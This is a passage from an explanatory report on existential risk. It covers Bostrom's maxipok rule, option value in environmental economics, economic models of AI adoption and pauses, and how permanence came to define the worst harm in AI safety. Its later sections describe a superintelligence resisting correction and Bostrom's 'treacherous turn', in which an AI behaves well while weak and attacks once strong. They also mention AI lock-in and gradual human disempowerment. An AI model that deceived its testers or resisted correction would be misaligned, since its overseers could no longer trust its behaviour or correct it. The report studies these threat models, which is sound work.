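The argument also depends on the total view. Someone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against those people's chances of living long enough to benefit. Bostrom (2026) examines this tradeoff for AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

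### How "waste" came to mean extinction

Bostrom subtitled his paper "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development" and used "waste" to mean what humanity loses through that delay. Many writers now use "astronomical waste" to mean what humanity would lose by never colonising space at all. According to the EA Forum entry, Carl Shulman wrote in 2012 of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal wrote in 2019 that extinction would be an "astronomical waste".

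Using "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction can be confusing, because Bostrom argued that waste from delay matters far less than the risk of losing everything. Some writers avoid this by calling the loss from extinction "astronomical stakes" instead.

### The maxipok rule

In 2002, Bostrom had already turned his concern about existential risk into a rule he called maxipok, short for "maximize the probability of an okay outcome". He defined an okay outcome as any that avoids existential disaster. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb rather than "a principle of absolute validity", since there are clearly other moral goals. It was meant to help people set priorities, because he feared that they would spend their efforts on projects that made them feel good instead of the most effective ones.

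Bostrom restated the rule in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, with a clearer limit on when it applies. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* puts it, maxipok is for people "pursuing the impartial good", meaning altruists who are trying to help humanity as a whole and have to choose where to begin. It isn't meant for a parent deciding how to look after a child or for someone keeping a promise.

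Maxipok, the rule of making extinction less likely, differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Bostrom points out that no action can completely rule out extinction, since a distant physical event could in theory destroy the Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case whatever people do, so under maximin, they should choose whatever is best if the end is near, which Bostrom says means they should all start partying.

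In the 2013 paper, Bostrom supports the rule with a calculation that leaves out space travel and computer minds. He supposes, as Parfit did, that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years, and that it can sustain at least a billion people at a time. With lives of about 100 years, that allows 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point removes one chance in 100 million of losing them. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by that chance gives an expected gain of 100 million lives, 100 times the gain from saving a million people for certain.

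The number of future people matters in this calculation, unlike in the comparison between delay and risk. With Sagan's 500 trillion future people, the same tiny cut in risk is worth 5 million lives, which still beats saving a million. It is worth only 300 lives if there would be 30 billion future people. Bostrom also assumes that humanity would last the whole billion years if it escaped the present danger, which critics doubt. Nobody could measure such a small change in risk, so the calculation is better used to illustrate scale than to choose between projects.

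### Why recoverable harms rank lower

In 2002, Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how severely. He called a risk "endurable" if those affected could recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it would kill them or permanently ruin their prospects. Existential risks are terminal risks that affect all humanity. He counted a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable for humanity, though he called both extremely horrible and noted that they could be terminal for persecuted groups.

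Bostrom also wrote that even the worst disasters in history, including the Black Death and both world wars, were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, because they had not significantly changed the total amount of human happiness and suffering or determined humanity's long-term fate.

A little algebra, which is not Bostrom's, makes the reason for this ranking clearer. Let p be the probability of an okay outcome, G the average value of okay outcomes and B the average value of existential catastrophes. The expected value of the future is then

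pG + (1 − p)B.

People could improve the future by raising p, G or B, but under maxipok they should work only on p. That makes sense if the gap between G and B is enormous and people can't change either one much. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* disputes the underlying assumption that nearly all possible futures are either very good or very bad.

A disaster from which humanity fully recovers slightly lowers G, the average value of okay outcomes, but does not change p, the probability of an okay outcome. Someone who followed maxipok strictly would therefore give no weight to preventing the disaster, however many people it killed, and would always choose even the smallest reduction in existential risk instead.

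Ranking by expected loss is less absolute than maxipok. If an existential catastrophe would mean losing 10¹⁶ lives, reducing its probability by one in 10 million is worth as much as preventing a recoverable disaster that is certain to kill a billion people. A reduction of only one in a billion would be worth less than preventing the disaster, but strict maxipok would still put it first, which is one reason to treat maxipok as a rule of thumb.

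Recoverable harms count under maxipok if they make an existential catastrophe more likely. Suppose a war would kill 100 million people and also raise existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the added risk amounts to an expected loss of 10 trillion lives, or 100,000 times the number killed in the war. Preventing the war would then be a high priority, mainly because of the added existential risk.

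People would support several of Bostrom's recommendations for ordinary reasons. He favoured peace, international cooperation and better monitoring of disease, which helps against small epidemics as well as pandemics that could end civilisation. But a government following maxipok would ignore the 1,000 certain deaths from AI medical advice when choosing what to prevent, unless those deaths made an existential catastrophe more likely. A government that instead calculated expected loss with 10¹⁶ future lives would rank preventing the deaths below any measure that removed more than a one-in-ten-trillion chance of existential catastrophe.

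## Option value: the economic case for extra caution before irreversible choices

Parfit and Bostrom rank extinction by how much it would destroy. Environmental economists have a separate argument for caution before irreversible choices. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares average benefits with average costs, ignores the value of being able to reconsider after learning more.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work published the same year by the economist Claude Henry examined decisions about developing wild land. Both showed that preservation deserves extra weight when development is permanent, its future costs are uncertain, and waiting will bring information. This holds even for a planner who is not averse to risk.

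### Why waiting can be worth more than it seems

Suppose a planner has to decide in each of two periods whether to preserve a tract of wild land or develop it. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows what the wild land will be worth in the second period, but everyone will know when that period begins.

Some invented numbers, which come from none of the papers, show how the premium arises. Development yields 10 in each period. Wild land yields nothing in the first period and either 0 or 34 in the second, with equal chance, perhaps because a plant growing there may turn out to contain a useful drug. The planner can expect the following totals:

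- Developing now yields 10 + 10 = 20.
- Preserving without learning yields 17. The planner has to go by the average value of the wild land, which is 17. That beats the 10 from developing in the second period, so the land stays wild.
- Preserving with learning yields 22. If the land turns out to be worth 34, the planner keeps it. If it turns out to be worth nothing, the planner develops it and gets 10. The average of 34 and 10 is 22.

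Taking the coming information into account raises the value of waiting from 17 to 22. Developing the land is worth 20, so the information changes the planner's decision from developing to waiting. The difference of 5 between 17 and 22 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when waiting will bring information.

In symbols, let W be the second-period value of wild land and D the second-period value of developed land, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. The quasi-option value is then

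E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]).

The first term is what the planner gets by learning the facts before choosing, and the second is what the planner gets by choosing from averages alone. The first can never be smaller than the second, because a planner who learns the facts can always ignore them and make the same choice. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain benefits with their averages.

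Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" because economists already used "option value" for something else. Someone unsure whether they will ever want to visit a canyon may pay more than the visit is worth to them on average to guarantee access, much as people buy insurance. This older kind of option value comes from aversion to risk. Fisher notes that it can be positive or negative and does not involve learning over time. The planner in the example gains 5 by waiting despite caring only about averages.

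Developing now can be the right choice despite the premium. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) gives the correct rule. The planner should develop now only if the advantage of doing so under ordinary analysis exceeds the quasi-option value plus any benefit that being able to develop later would have even without new information. In the example, the ordinary advantage is 20 − 17 = 3, the quasi-option value is 5 and the other benefit is zero, so the planner should wait.

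Investment theorists use a different measure, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made popular. It is the value of the best plan when the planner can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. In the example these plans are worth 22 and 20, so the option to postpone is worth 2. The quasi-option value measures what learning adds once the planner has decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net gain from being able to wait. Traeger explains that later work showed this difference, although Fisher had argued that the two measures were the same.

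### When waiting earns no premium

Information has value to the planner only if it could change the decision. Suppose the wild land will be worth either 12 or 22 instead of 0 or 34. The average is still 17, but the planner would now keep the land wild in either case, since both values exceed 10. Learning the land's true value would not change the decision, so preserving is worth 17 and developing now is better.

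The premium also requires some chance that the planner will learn the land's value before the second period. If that chance is p, preserving is worth 17 + 5p, which beats developing only if p is above 60%. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

The planner also needs some idea of the probabilities. With learning, preserving is better if the chance that the land will be worth 34 is above about 42%; without learning, the threshold is about 59%. The prospect of learning therefore justifies preservation at lower probabilities, but a planner who thought the chance was 10% should still develop the land.

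Option value is hard to calculate for disasters with no track record. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes cases where people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, and notes that some people seem to think the risk of an AI catastrophe is one of these. Option value gives such people a reason to want more information, but not a way to calculate how much they should give up to wait for it.

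### Precaution can be irreversible too

Wild land is an easy case because only one of the two choices is permanent. Pollution is harder because a policy to reduce it can also commit people to costs they will never recover, as Pindyck (1998) points out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke, for example, cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Ordinary analysis makes acting now look better than it is by overlooking these unrecoverable costs, but also worse than it is by overlooking the permanence of environmental damage. The net bias can therefore favor either acting now or waiting.

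Whether to wait before taking a precaution depends on whether it will still work once people know if they need it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter costs 10 and prevents future damage that will turn out to be either 0 or 24, with equal chance. Installing it now has an expected net benefit of 12 − 10 = 2. If the filter would work just as well after scientists have measured the damage, waiting is better. The company would then install it only if the damage is 24, which gives an equal chance of gaining 14 or 0, for an average of 7. If the filter works only when installed now, waiting yields nothing, so the company should install it now.

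*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the same conflict in climate policy, where people might want to emit less in case the damage is permanent, or invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves useless. According to Pindyck, Kolstad found in an earlier model that faster learning is a reason to emit less now if the full cost of controlling emissions can be recovered, but that the effect is ambiguous if part of it can't.

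Many economists nonetheless believed that expecting better climate science was a reason to cut emissions sooner. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming doesn't meet the known conditions under which that conclusion follows. In the working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical climate model and found that for most parameter values, people who expect to learn more should cut emissions less now. One possible reason is that they can cut more deeply later if the news is bad.

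Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the result that Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. They argue that it also holds widely when people can choose how much to develop and benefits do not rise in proportion, and that the exceptions are special cases that probably matter little in practice. They define the irreversibility effect as making a choice closer to the most flexible one when better information is coming. The effect therefore does not always favour the environment, because the most flexible choice may be to delay building something expensive.

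*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, an earlier paper by Fisher and Hanemann (1986), compares how much later information would be worth to the planner after each action. The premium is the difference between the two values. Developing wild land leaves nothing to decide, so later information would have no value and the whole premium of 5 goes to preservation. When both actions leave something to decide, the premium is smaller and goes to the action after which information would be more useful.

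AI policy can do irreversible harm by delaying a system or by releasing it. Delay could lead to the deaths that Barnett worries about, and a government that releases a system nobody can switch off cannot act on what it learns later. The option-value argument supports measures that can be undone, such as a temporary limit on a system that developers could still release the following year, but it does not by itself show which mistake is worse.

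### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with uncertain dangers. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments should not put off cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible merely because the science is not fully certain. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) calls weak versions like this sensible. A version that demanded precaution against every possible harm would be much less useful, because regulation can also cause harm, so the rule would forbid regulation too.

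In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) uses option value to make the precautionary principle more precise. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm, and do not know how likely or how large it is, should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as paying a premium to keep things as they are while regulators gather information. By this reasoning, a government could require a developer to keep a way of shutting down an AI system even if it is not convinced that the system is dangerous.

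Sunstein also proposes a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for special precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. Extinction falls under both principles, but having two makes sense because the reasons for them differ. Option value depends on learning more later, whereas a very large expected loss can justify precaution even if nobody ever will.

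Some opponents of AI regulation appeal instead to an "innovation principle", under which regulators should protect the benefits of new technology. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that weak forms of the two principles are compatible because both require a full account of the losses from regulators' mistakes. A regulator can mistakenly block a safe system or allow a dangerous one. An analysis that ignores option value understates the loss from allowing a dangerous system if it cannot be withdrawn, and overstates the loss from blocking a safe one if the developer can release it later.

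### Extinction would end every later choice

Option value is a reason to prevent extinction even for people who doubt that humanity's future will be good. If humanity survives, later generations can learn more about what is valuable and act on what they learn. Bostrom used this kind of argument in his 2013 paper on existential risk. It also fits Parfit's belief that ethics is still at an early stage, since people who expect moral progress should expect their descendants to judge better.

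A small calculation shows how much the argument can do. Suppose that extinction has a value of 0, and that the future has a 40% chance of being good, worth 100, and a 60% chance of being bad, worth −100. If nobody could ever change course, survival would be worth 40 − 60 = −20, which is worse than extinction. Now suppose that people in a bad future have some chance, c, of recognising the problem and reforming their world enough to bring its value up to 0. Survival is then worth

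40 − 60(1 − c).

| Chance that people correct a bad future (c) | Expected value of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | −20 |
| 1 in 3 | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 |
| Certain | 40 |

With these odds, survival is better than extinction if a bad future has more than a one-in-three chance of being corrected. Reform might also turn a bad future into a good one, which would strengthen the case for survival.

The serious objection is that c could be close to zero in the futures where option value is most needed. A future might be bad because the people in charge don't care about the suffering they cause, or because they profit from it, so they would have no wish to change course even though they could. In other bad futures, people might want to change course but be unable to because a dictator or an AI system has taken permanent control. This would be an example of lock-in, which means entering a state of society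 that is extremely unlikely ever to end. Survival would have little option value in either kind of future.

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* also argues, more generally, that delay is better than acting now only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action to have better results by then. The post treats reversibility as a matter of degree. A society with free debate and changes of government would have a much higher c than a stable dictatorship, so someone who relies on the option value of survival has a reason to protect those institutions too.

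Option value adds little for people who are confident that the future will be good. If the chance of a good future is 99%, survival is worth 98 with no possibility of correction and 99 with certain correction. These people have a strong reason to prevent extinction, but it comes almost entirely from the expected value of the future. Both arguments, from expected value and from option value, assume that the value of future lives counts.

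The case for waiting for information also depends on having a source of information other than the catastrophe itself. If a catastrophe could arrive at any moment without warning and would kill everyone, nobody could learn from it in time. Pindyck describes a model in which pollution makes such a catastrophe more likely, and reports that this kind of uncertainty has little effect beyond raising the discount rate, because people have less reason to plan for years they may not live to see. Such a danger may still be well worth reducing because of its expected loss.

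### What economists' models imply for adopting AI

Economists have recently applied these ideas to AI, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they expect people to learn about its dangers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider an economy in which each sector, such as education or finance, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have already switched cannot switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

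In the model, a sector should switch when its present gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is in the near future, how likely the sector is to be stuck, and how much damage would follow. People think a disaster is less likely the longer society goes without one. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that a disaster will ever happen, and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, will take an average of 20 years to arrive. By their formula, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

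They conclude that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once a disaster seems unlikely. In their example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, half the sectors using the new one cannot switch back after a disaster, and yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. They assume that society is indifferent to risk, so the caution comes from irreversibility and learning, as it does in the example of the wild land.

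In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, they assume that more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them. Bostrom argues similarly for putting safety before speed. Private firms, however, would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage.

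These timescales are illustrations rather than forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so that it would also cover lesser disasters. In their model, society can respond to a disaster by abandoning the technology wherever that is still possible, which it could not do after extinction.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to a different assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using AI in the real world. His model has two periods, and if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy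 that uses it.

This example illustrates the difference in Gans's model, using numbers chosen for this report and no discounting. Suppose that using AI throughout the economy brings benefits of 10 per period but has a 35% chance of also causing damage of 30 per period. On average, this produces a loss of 0.5 per period, so nobody should adopt it if they can't learn from using it. The table gives the expected total over two periods when they can.

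| Share of the economy using AI in the first period | If people can withdraw AI later | If people cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 2.75 | 1 |
| All | 6 | −1 |

If people can withdraw AI, they should adopt it everywhere at once. They lose 0.5 on average in the first period but learn for certain whether AI is harmful. In the second period they stop if it is and continue if it isn't, which is worth 6.5 on average. If they cannot withdraw AI, adopting it everywhere loses 0.5 on average in each period. Adopting it in half the economy is then better than adopting it everywhere or not at all, because it gives them a fair chance of discovering the harm while limiting how much of the economy must keep using it.

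Learning by doing can also justify more caution. If the chance of harm were 30%, full adoption would be worth 2 even without learning. But if nobody could withdraw AI, starting with half the economy would be worth 3. Gans finds more generally that when adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes optimists slow down and can make pessimists speed up. Lab learning also makes optimists slow down, but it doesn't change pessimists' choices.

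Gans drops Fisher and Hanemann's explicit assumption that information arrives whatever the planner does. If people can learn only by acting, inaction preserves the choice but gives them nothing to base it on. Gans's paper on pacing AI cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when nobody knows which kind of learning to expect.

Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and respond to. After extinction, nobody would be left to withdraw AI, so learning by doing would help prevent it only if smaller failures gave warning first. They do in Barnett's example of aircraft, but an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist control might give no such warning. There is therefore a case for using AI widely and watching for trouble if we expect plenty of warning,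 and for relying on tests and research before release if we expect little.

Gans also suggests ways to keep options open without stopping adoption, such as funding several different AI designs. If the dominant design turned out to be dangerous, regulators could then move people to another.

### Using the time to make AI safer

Delay can be valuable even if nobody learns whether AI is dangerous. In Gan's model, researchers use the time to make AI safer. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. Under that assumption, a 12-month pause at the start of the critical period reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan chose 8.3% to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgment that good regulation would lower the risk to about 40%, so this result is not evidence that a pause would work.

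The model is more informative about what would happen if the assumption were wrong. By the same arithmetic, a pause would reduce the risk only to about 57% if research were half as productive. If research achieved nothing, the pause would slightly increase the risk, to about 76%, because the existing AI system could still cause a catastrophe during it. For Gan, a delay is therefore worthwhile when the safety gained outweighs the danger during the delay. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence has the same condition.

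The value of a pause also depends on how companies use it. During a pause, a company could give the computing power it had used to improve AI either to its customers or to safety researchers. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed if customers get all the company's computing power, including the small share that safety research normally uses. It grows at more than twice its usual speed if the power freed by the pause goes to safety researchers. A pause early in the period also adds little danger, because three quarters of the risk at full speed comes in the last three months, when AI is most capable.

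A regulator might want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below about 5% and that AI will arrive no more than a year late. Gan calculates that to keep both promises, the most powerful system would need to be about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without safety research. If research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as assumed, nobody could guarantee that reduction in time, even if all computing power went to safety. The regulator would then have to accept a longer delay or more risk.

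A small real example comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that slowing the growth of AI capabilities could allow another year or two for safety work and testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and smaller-scale research continued during the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is right, the delay gave the rest of the world very little extra time, and its value depends mostly on what Anthropic's own researchers achieved during the six weeks.

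## How permanence came to define the worst harm in AI safety

Environmental economists put a value on being able to reconsider a choice. Permanence became part of AI safety's idea of the worst harm mostly through a different line of thought, which began with the debate over nuclear weapons in the early 1980s.

Writers on AI safety have used permanence in three ways. Some use it to measure the loss, since extinction permanently takes away a long future. Some count a disaster among the worst only if it is permanent, which excludes harms people could eventually undo. Others warn engineers that nobody will be able to fix the design and try again after a fatal failure. A person can accept one of these ideas and reject another. For example, someone who gives no weight to people not yet born may still be alarmed by an AI system that has to work the first time.

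### Nuclear war and the generations after it

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) argued that a full-scale nuclear war could make the Earth unfit for human life, for instance by damaging the ozone layer and the climate. He thought the explosions and radiation were exceedingly unlikely to kill everyone directly, and he accepted that the Earth might withstand the war's other effects.

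Schell called extinction a "second death", separate from the deaths of everyone alive, and imagined two catastrophes to show the difference. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and may one day repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early. Schell thought that losing all future generations would be "in a sense even huger" than the untimely death of everyone in the world. Parfit's comparison, published two years later, isolates the same loss by keeping the number of deaths nearly equal.

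Schell asked what crime it would be to prevent people from existing, and against whom, rather than measuring this loss by counting lives. His answer drew on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a "common world" of institutions, art, science and thought, which people enter at birth and leave behind when they die. Extinction would end that world, whereas an individual death does not harm it.

He also argued that extinction belongs in a different category from every other risk. He wrote that the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite", and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". If humanity loses this gamble, "neither we nor anyone else will ever get another chance". He concluded that people should treat the possibility of extinction as morally equivalent to its certainty.

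If extinction counts as an infinite loss, it outranks every other harm, but comparing expected losses can't help us choose between two policies that both carry some risk of it. A 1% chance and a 10% chance of an infinite loss have the same infinite expected loss. This is a practical problem because, as Schell himself pointed out about nuclear weapons, governments could destroy the weapons, the factories and even the blueprints, and people would still know the physics and could rebuild everything within decades. Every policy therefore leaves some risk of extinction, and policies should be compared by how much risk they leave.

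In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) discussed new findings that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could severely cool the climate. Some people argued that several hundred million deaths and the death of everyone differed by only one order of magnitude. Sagan replied that they were leaving out the people who would never be born. He estimated that there would be 500 trillion of them, assuming humanity would otherwise last about 10 million years, as a typical successful species does. A war that killed 500 million people would take a millionth as many lives, so he described the stakes of extinction as a million times greater.

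Sagan offered the number for those who wanted extinction expressed in figures, but he also mentioned other possible measures of the loss, including culture, science, and the significance of the lives of ancestors who had contributed to their descendants' future. He called extinction "the undoing of the human enterprise".

In a 1990 book, Sagan and Richard Turco still described extinction as something like a million times worse. Rendall (2012) cites this phrase alongside Parfit's argument in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*. He also cites the judge Richard Posner, who in 2004 put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion and called the estimate very conservative. That is a little under $100,000 for each person then alive, or $1.20 for each of Sagan's future people.

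### How permanence entered the definition

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Schell and Sagan had written about human extinction, but Bostrom's definition also covers disasters that people survive. These count only if the loss is permanent, so even a stifling worldwide dark age would not qualify if it eventually ended.

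Bostrom applied the same test to smaller disasters. He counted death, permanent severe brain damage and life imprisonment as "terminal" outcomes for one person, and gave genocide and permanent enslavement as examples for a people.

He sorted existential disasters into four kinds:

- In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster.
- In a "crunch", people survive but permanently lose the chance to develop into something greater, which he called posthumanity.
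- In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value.

Bostrom included AI among the bangs, which he ranked roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing that person in the process.

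The length of the future plays only a small part in the 2002 paper. Bostrom lists it last among the features that make existential risks special, and says that if people take the welfare of future generations into account, the harm is multiplied by a factor that depends on how much they discount the future. A reader could therefore accept his definition while giving future people little weight. A year later, in the astronomical waste paper, Bostrom repeated the definition word for word and made the size of the future the main reason to care about existential risk.

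The definition also contains a judgment about value. Bostrom acknowledged that counting extinction as a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse than never existing. He made the judgment more explicit in *Existential Risk*, a later paper on the maxipok rule, which describes the loss as the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the "potential for desirable future development". The new wording also requires the extinction to be "premature".

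The definition of existential risk gradually came to include future generations. In 2002, the widest scope in Bostrom's classification was "global", meaning all of humankind and its successors. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, discusses a chart from a 2008 book that classifies existential risks as "transgenerational", meaning that they affect everyone who could ever exist as well as the people now alive. That classification makes it harder to separate the claim that a loss is permanent from the claim that it has an enormous number of victims.

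Other writers on AI adopted Bostrom's definition, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). LessWrong, the forum he started, traces its focus on existential risk to the astronomical waste paper. One version of the forum's *Existential risk* entry describes permanent consequences "which can never be undone", while another requires only that the consequences be "astronomically large".

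In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition keeps permanence as a condition, because people cannot recover a potential that no longer exists. Greaves contrasts definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on lost expected value. Under the latter, a large enough temporary disaster could count as an existential catastrophe.

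Recent work on AI has mostly kept permanence as the test. Sienicki and Sienicki recognise three existential outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) and exclude any disaster after which people could still restore both civilisation and their influence over it. They apply the test so strictly that Schell's sterilised population would not yet count as extinct. Anyone predicting its extinction would have to state their assumptions about biology and technology, presumably including whether anyone could find a cure before the last people died.

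### No second attempt

Bostrom's 2002 paper also warns engineers that existential risks cannot be handled in the usual way, by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and doing better next time. Because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", people have to foresee new dangers and pay to prevent them. Schell had made a similar point about nuclear war. He found it barely conceivable that some gifted new animal would study the remains of human civilisation to work out what had gone wrong.

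Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new kind of machine has a 50% chance of failing on the first attempt, and engineers learn enough from each failure to halve the chance of the next. If they survive their failures, the chance that three attempts in a row all fail is 50% × 25% × 12.5%, or about 1.6%. If the first failure kills them, their chance of never succeeding with the same machine is 50%.

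The argument gives a reason to think extinction is more likely than experience with ordinary technology suggests. It does not claim that extinction would be any worse, so it works just as well for someone who cares only about people now alive.

Yudkowsky's 2008 paper applied this reasoning to AI. He argued that if an AI's intelligence might increase suddenly, its designers need methods that would still work when they can no longer monitor or rewrite it against its will. Bostrom made the same idea central to *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that once an unfriendly superintelligence exists, it would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so "we will only get one chance".

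A nuclear war might rule out a second chance by killing everyone, but a superintelligence could rule one out while everyone was still alive, because it would resist correction. Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. If that could happen, good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of safety.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can learn from mistakes only until an AI is able to kill everyone, after which the design has to work. They compare the problem to building space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but often cannot reach for repairs after launch.

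The argument's strength depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to more powerful ones. In the example above, two harmless failures in weaker machines would reduce the risk on the first dangerous attempt from 50% to 12.5% if the lessons carried over completely, but would leave it at 50% if they did not carry over at all. Barnett's comparison with aircraft depends on most lessons carrying over, while the treacherous turn is a reason to expect the most important ones will not.

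The idea of a single attempt also fits some AI disasters better than others. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might gradually lose their influence by handing more and more decisions to AI systems, until they had no realistic way to take those decisions back. This could happen without a decisive incident. People could have many chances to change course, as long as they kept the right to decide and had something to replace the systems with. The danger would then be that they failed to use those chances in time.

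The founders of AI safety seldom cite the economics of option value, even though they too were concerned with irreversible choices. Bostrom's astronomical waste paper compares risk with delay, which is close to the question Arrow and Fisher studied. But its notes cite mainly work on computing, nanotechnology and forecasting, and none of the option-value literature. In 2002 he used economics to point out that markets may provide too little protection against existential risk, because the protection benefits everyone whether or not they pay. His 2013 paper appeals to option value but does not calculate a premium for waiting.

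Quasi-option value depends on useful information arriving in time, while the argument that there will be no second attempt starts from the worry that the most useful information, how a powerful AI actually fails, will arrive too late.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

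The signatories singled out extinction without saying why. They did not mention permanence, future generations or the difficulty of learning from a fatal failure. Because the statement was so brief, people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because eight billion people would die could support it as readily as someone who counts 500 trillion future lives.

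The statement also left the ranking vague. It placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not above them, though either could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. The statement is good evidence that many leading figures took extinction seriously, but not that they accepted Bostrom's reasons for ranking it first.

### What companies and governments count

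Companies and lawmakers have since had to decide which AI harms call for special rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles the most severe risks from its models, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (EU). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the values and behaviour the company wants its AI, Claude, to have. In the EU, the main texts are the AI Act of 2024 and a 2025 code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with it.

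| Document | Deaths or money | Permanence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | One of five criteria for the closest tracking: harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident | Not part of the definition of systemic risk |
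| Askell and colleagues, constitution for Claude | No general numerical threshold | Humanity needs to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes" |
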